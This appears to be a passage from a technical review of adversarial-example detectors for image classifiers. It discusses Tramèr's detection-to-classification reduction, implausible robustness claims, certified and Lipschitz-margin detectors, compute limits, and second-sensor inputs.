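For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implies a classifier better than any known at the time. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most of them. But for Hu and colleagues' 2019 detector, which combines a noise check with a step count, the implied classifier is only two points better than the state of the art.

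Two of the 14, the log-odds test and Hu and colleagues' detector, are noise tests. Feature squeezing is a consistency check, as is the pixel-masking method, which compares the label before and after hiding the pixels that mattered most. The dropout detector is similar to the noise tests, but it adds randomness to the network instead of the image. Most of the others look for unusual features. The 14 do not include SafetyNet or any check that uses a second sensor or task.

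The results Raghuram and colleagues report for their detector, which combines evidence from all layers, are the clearest case of a claim that can't be right. On MNIST, they tested it against attacks that could change an image by an L2 distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another. Yet the reported error rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%.

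Many of the 14 papers reported results only for particular attacks, and these results may not have been intended as claims of robustness against every attack within the budget. Tramèr treats the papers' figures as estimates of the worst case, so his argument gives no reason to doubt them as evidence about known attacks.

Only the log-odds test and pixel masking pass the check. The log-odds test's implied robust accuracy of 66% seems to come from the defence-aware results for the 7-layer network of Roth and colleagues, which missed 24.5% of attacks, flagged 2.8% of clean images and mislabelled 6.2% of them. The defence-unaware results for their wide ResNet would imply 95% at 4/255, which exceeds even the accuracy of today's most robust classifier on clean images. But the lower figure was also wrong, because attacks by other researchers later cut the test's detection rate to zero. The check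 can expose claims that are too good, but passing it doesn't show that a claim is true.

### Certified detectors and classifiers

Results that come with a proof avoid the problem of weak attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves that the classifier is robust within the budget. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any attack within that budget, because no such attack can succeed on an image with this proof.

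Tramèr compared a certified classifier from Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021). The classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector therefore had nearly the same accuracy as the classifier at twice the budget, which almost exactly matches the factor of two in the theorem. Two pairs of numbers are limited evidence, and Tramèr notes that computing power matters more for certified defenses. In principle, someone with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

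In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) extended the certified detector by giving the network several "reject" classes instead of one. They found that simply adding classes could leave some unused, so they changed the training to spread rejected inputs among them. This improved the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

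A newer approach limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. Networks with such a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, lead certified classification on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, used the same idea for detection. Let q be the margin, the highest score minus the second highest, and let L be the Lipschitz constant. For changes measured by L2 distance, they prove that any successful attack satisfies

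$$q(\hat{x}) \leq \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\hat{x} - x\| - q(x).$$

The attacker has to use up the clean image's margin before building a margin for the wrong class, and L limits the total change in margin. With L = 1 and a budget of 0.5, an adversarial input can have a margin of at most 0.71. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of 0.71 or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, but it also rejects any clean image with a margin that small. If the guarantee only has to cover clean images the detector accepts, half that threshold is enough, which again matches the factor of two in the theorem.

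Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every attack tested within the budget, and the proof covered 62% to 82% of these attacks. But checking whether the proof applies requires the original clean image, so a defender can't tell whether it covers a new input.

One of the two detectors also had a very high false positive rate, rejecting 93.6% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.5. Training the classifier on adversarial inputs reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. The improvement came from making the classifier more robust, as the link between detection and classification would suggest. On ImageNet, with a much smaller budget of 0.1, the false positive rate was 3.6%.

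### Where the argument stops

The main gap in the argument is speed. The implied classifier has to search around every rejected image, and no known method is sure to find an accepted one in a reasonable time. Fast detection could therefore be easier than fast classification without contradicting the theorem.

Tramèr doubts that this explains the high robustness claimed for detectors, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers much more robust. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty seems to be generalizing to new images. The theorem's construction adds computation but no training data. In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested defences that use extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed classifiers.

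Computation can still matter in principle. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input is provably safer than one with a fixed model. The task relies on cryptography and each question has many valid answers, so it is weak evidence about labelling photographs. They point out that Tramèr's result does not cover their setting, where attackers can submit any input and both sides have limited computing power.

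The number of valid answers matters for models that write text. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied a similar setting and proved that detecting harmful inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, they found a case where, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attack.

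The theorem also covers only the worst change within a set distance, so a detector's success against attackers who don't know about the defence implies nothing about a robust classifier. The theorem doesn't apply to patches either, because patch size is not a proper distance. Two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size, so the step in the proof that adds two distances fails.

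### A second sensor that the attacker cannot touch

Tramèr does not discuss detectors with a second sensor, so what follows is an inference from the theorem. Suppose a system receives an image x and a depth reading s, and the attacker can change only the image. The distance between two such pairs can be defined as

$$d\big((x,s),(x',s')\big) = \begin{cases} \|x - x'\| & \text{if } s = s', \\ M & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

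where M is larger than any possible change to an image. This is a proper distance, so the theorem applies. A check that is robust to image changes of size ε implies a classifier that is robust to image changes of size ε/2 and also receives the clean depth reading.

That classifier may be much less surprising than one that has only the image. If depth alone identifies 92% of objects, a classifier that ignores the image has 92% accuracy whatever the attacker does to it. A claim of 90% robust detection would then need no breakthrough. It should be compared with the best classifier that can use both the altered image and the clean depth reading, not with the 75% or 79% that image classifiers reach.

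The allowance to make depends on how informative the sensor is. In one data set that Zheng and colleagues used, depth alone gave only 40% accuracy. A claim of 90% there would still be remarkable, because the implied classifier would have to get much of its accuracy from the altered image. Depth could make this easier by ruling out objects of a different shape, so that the classifier would need the image only to tell the remaining candidates apart.

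This reasoning fails if the attacker can change the second reading too, as the attack on SceneProof did by altering the depth map. It also makes no exception for checks that compute both readings from a single file.
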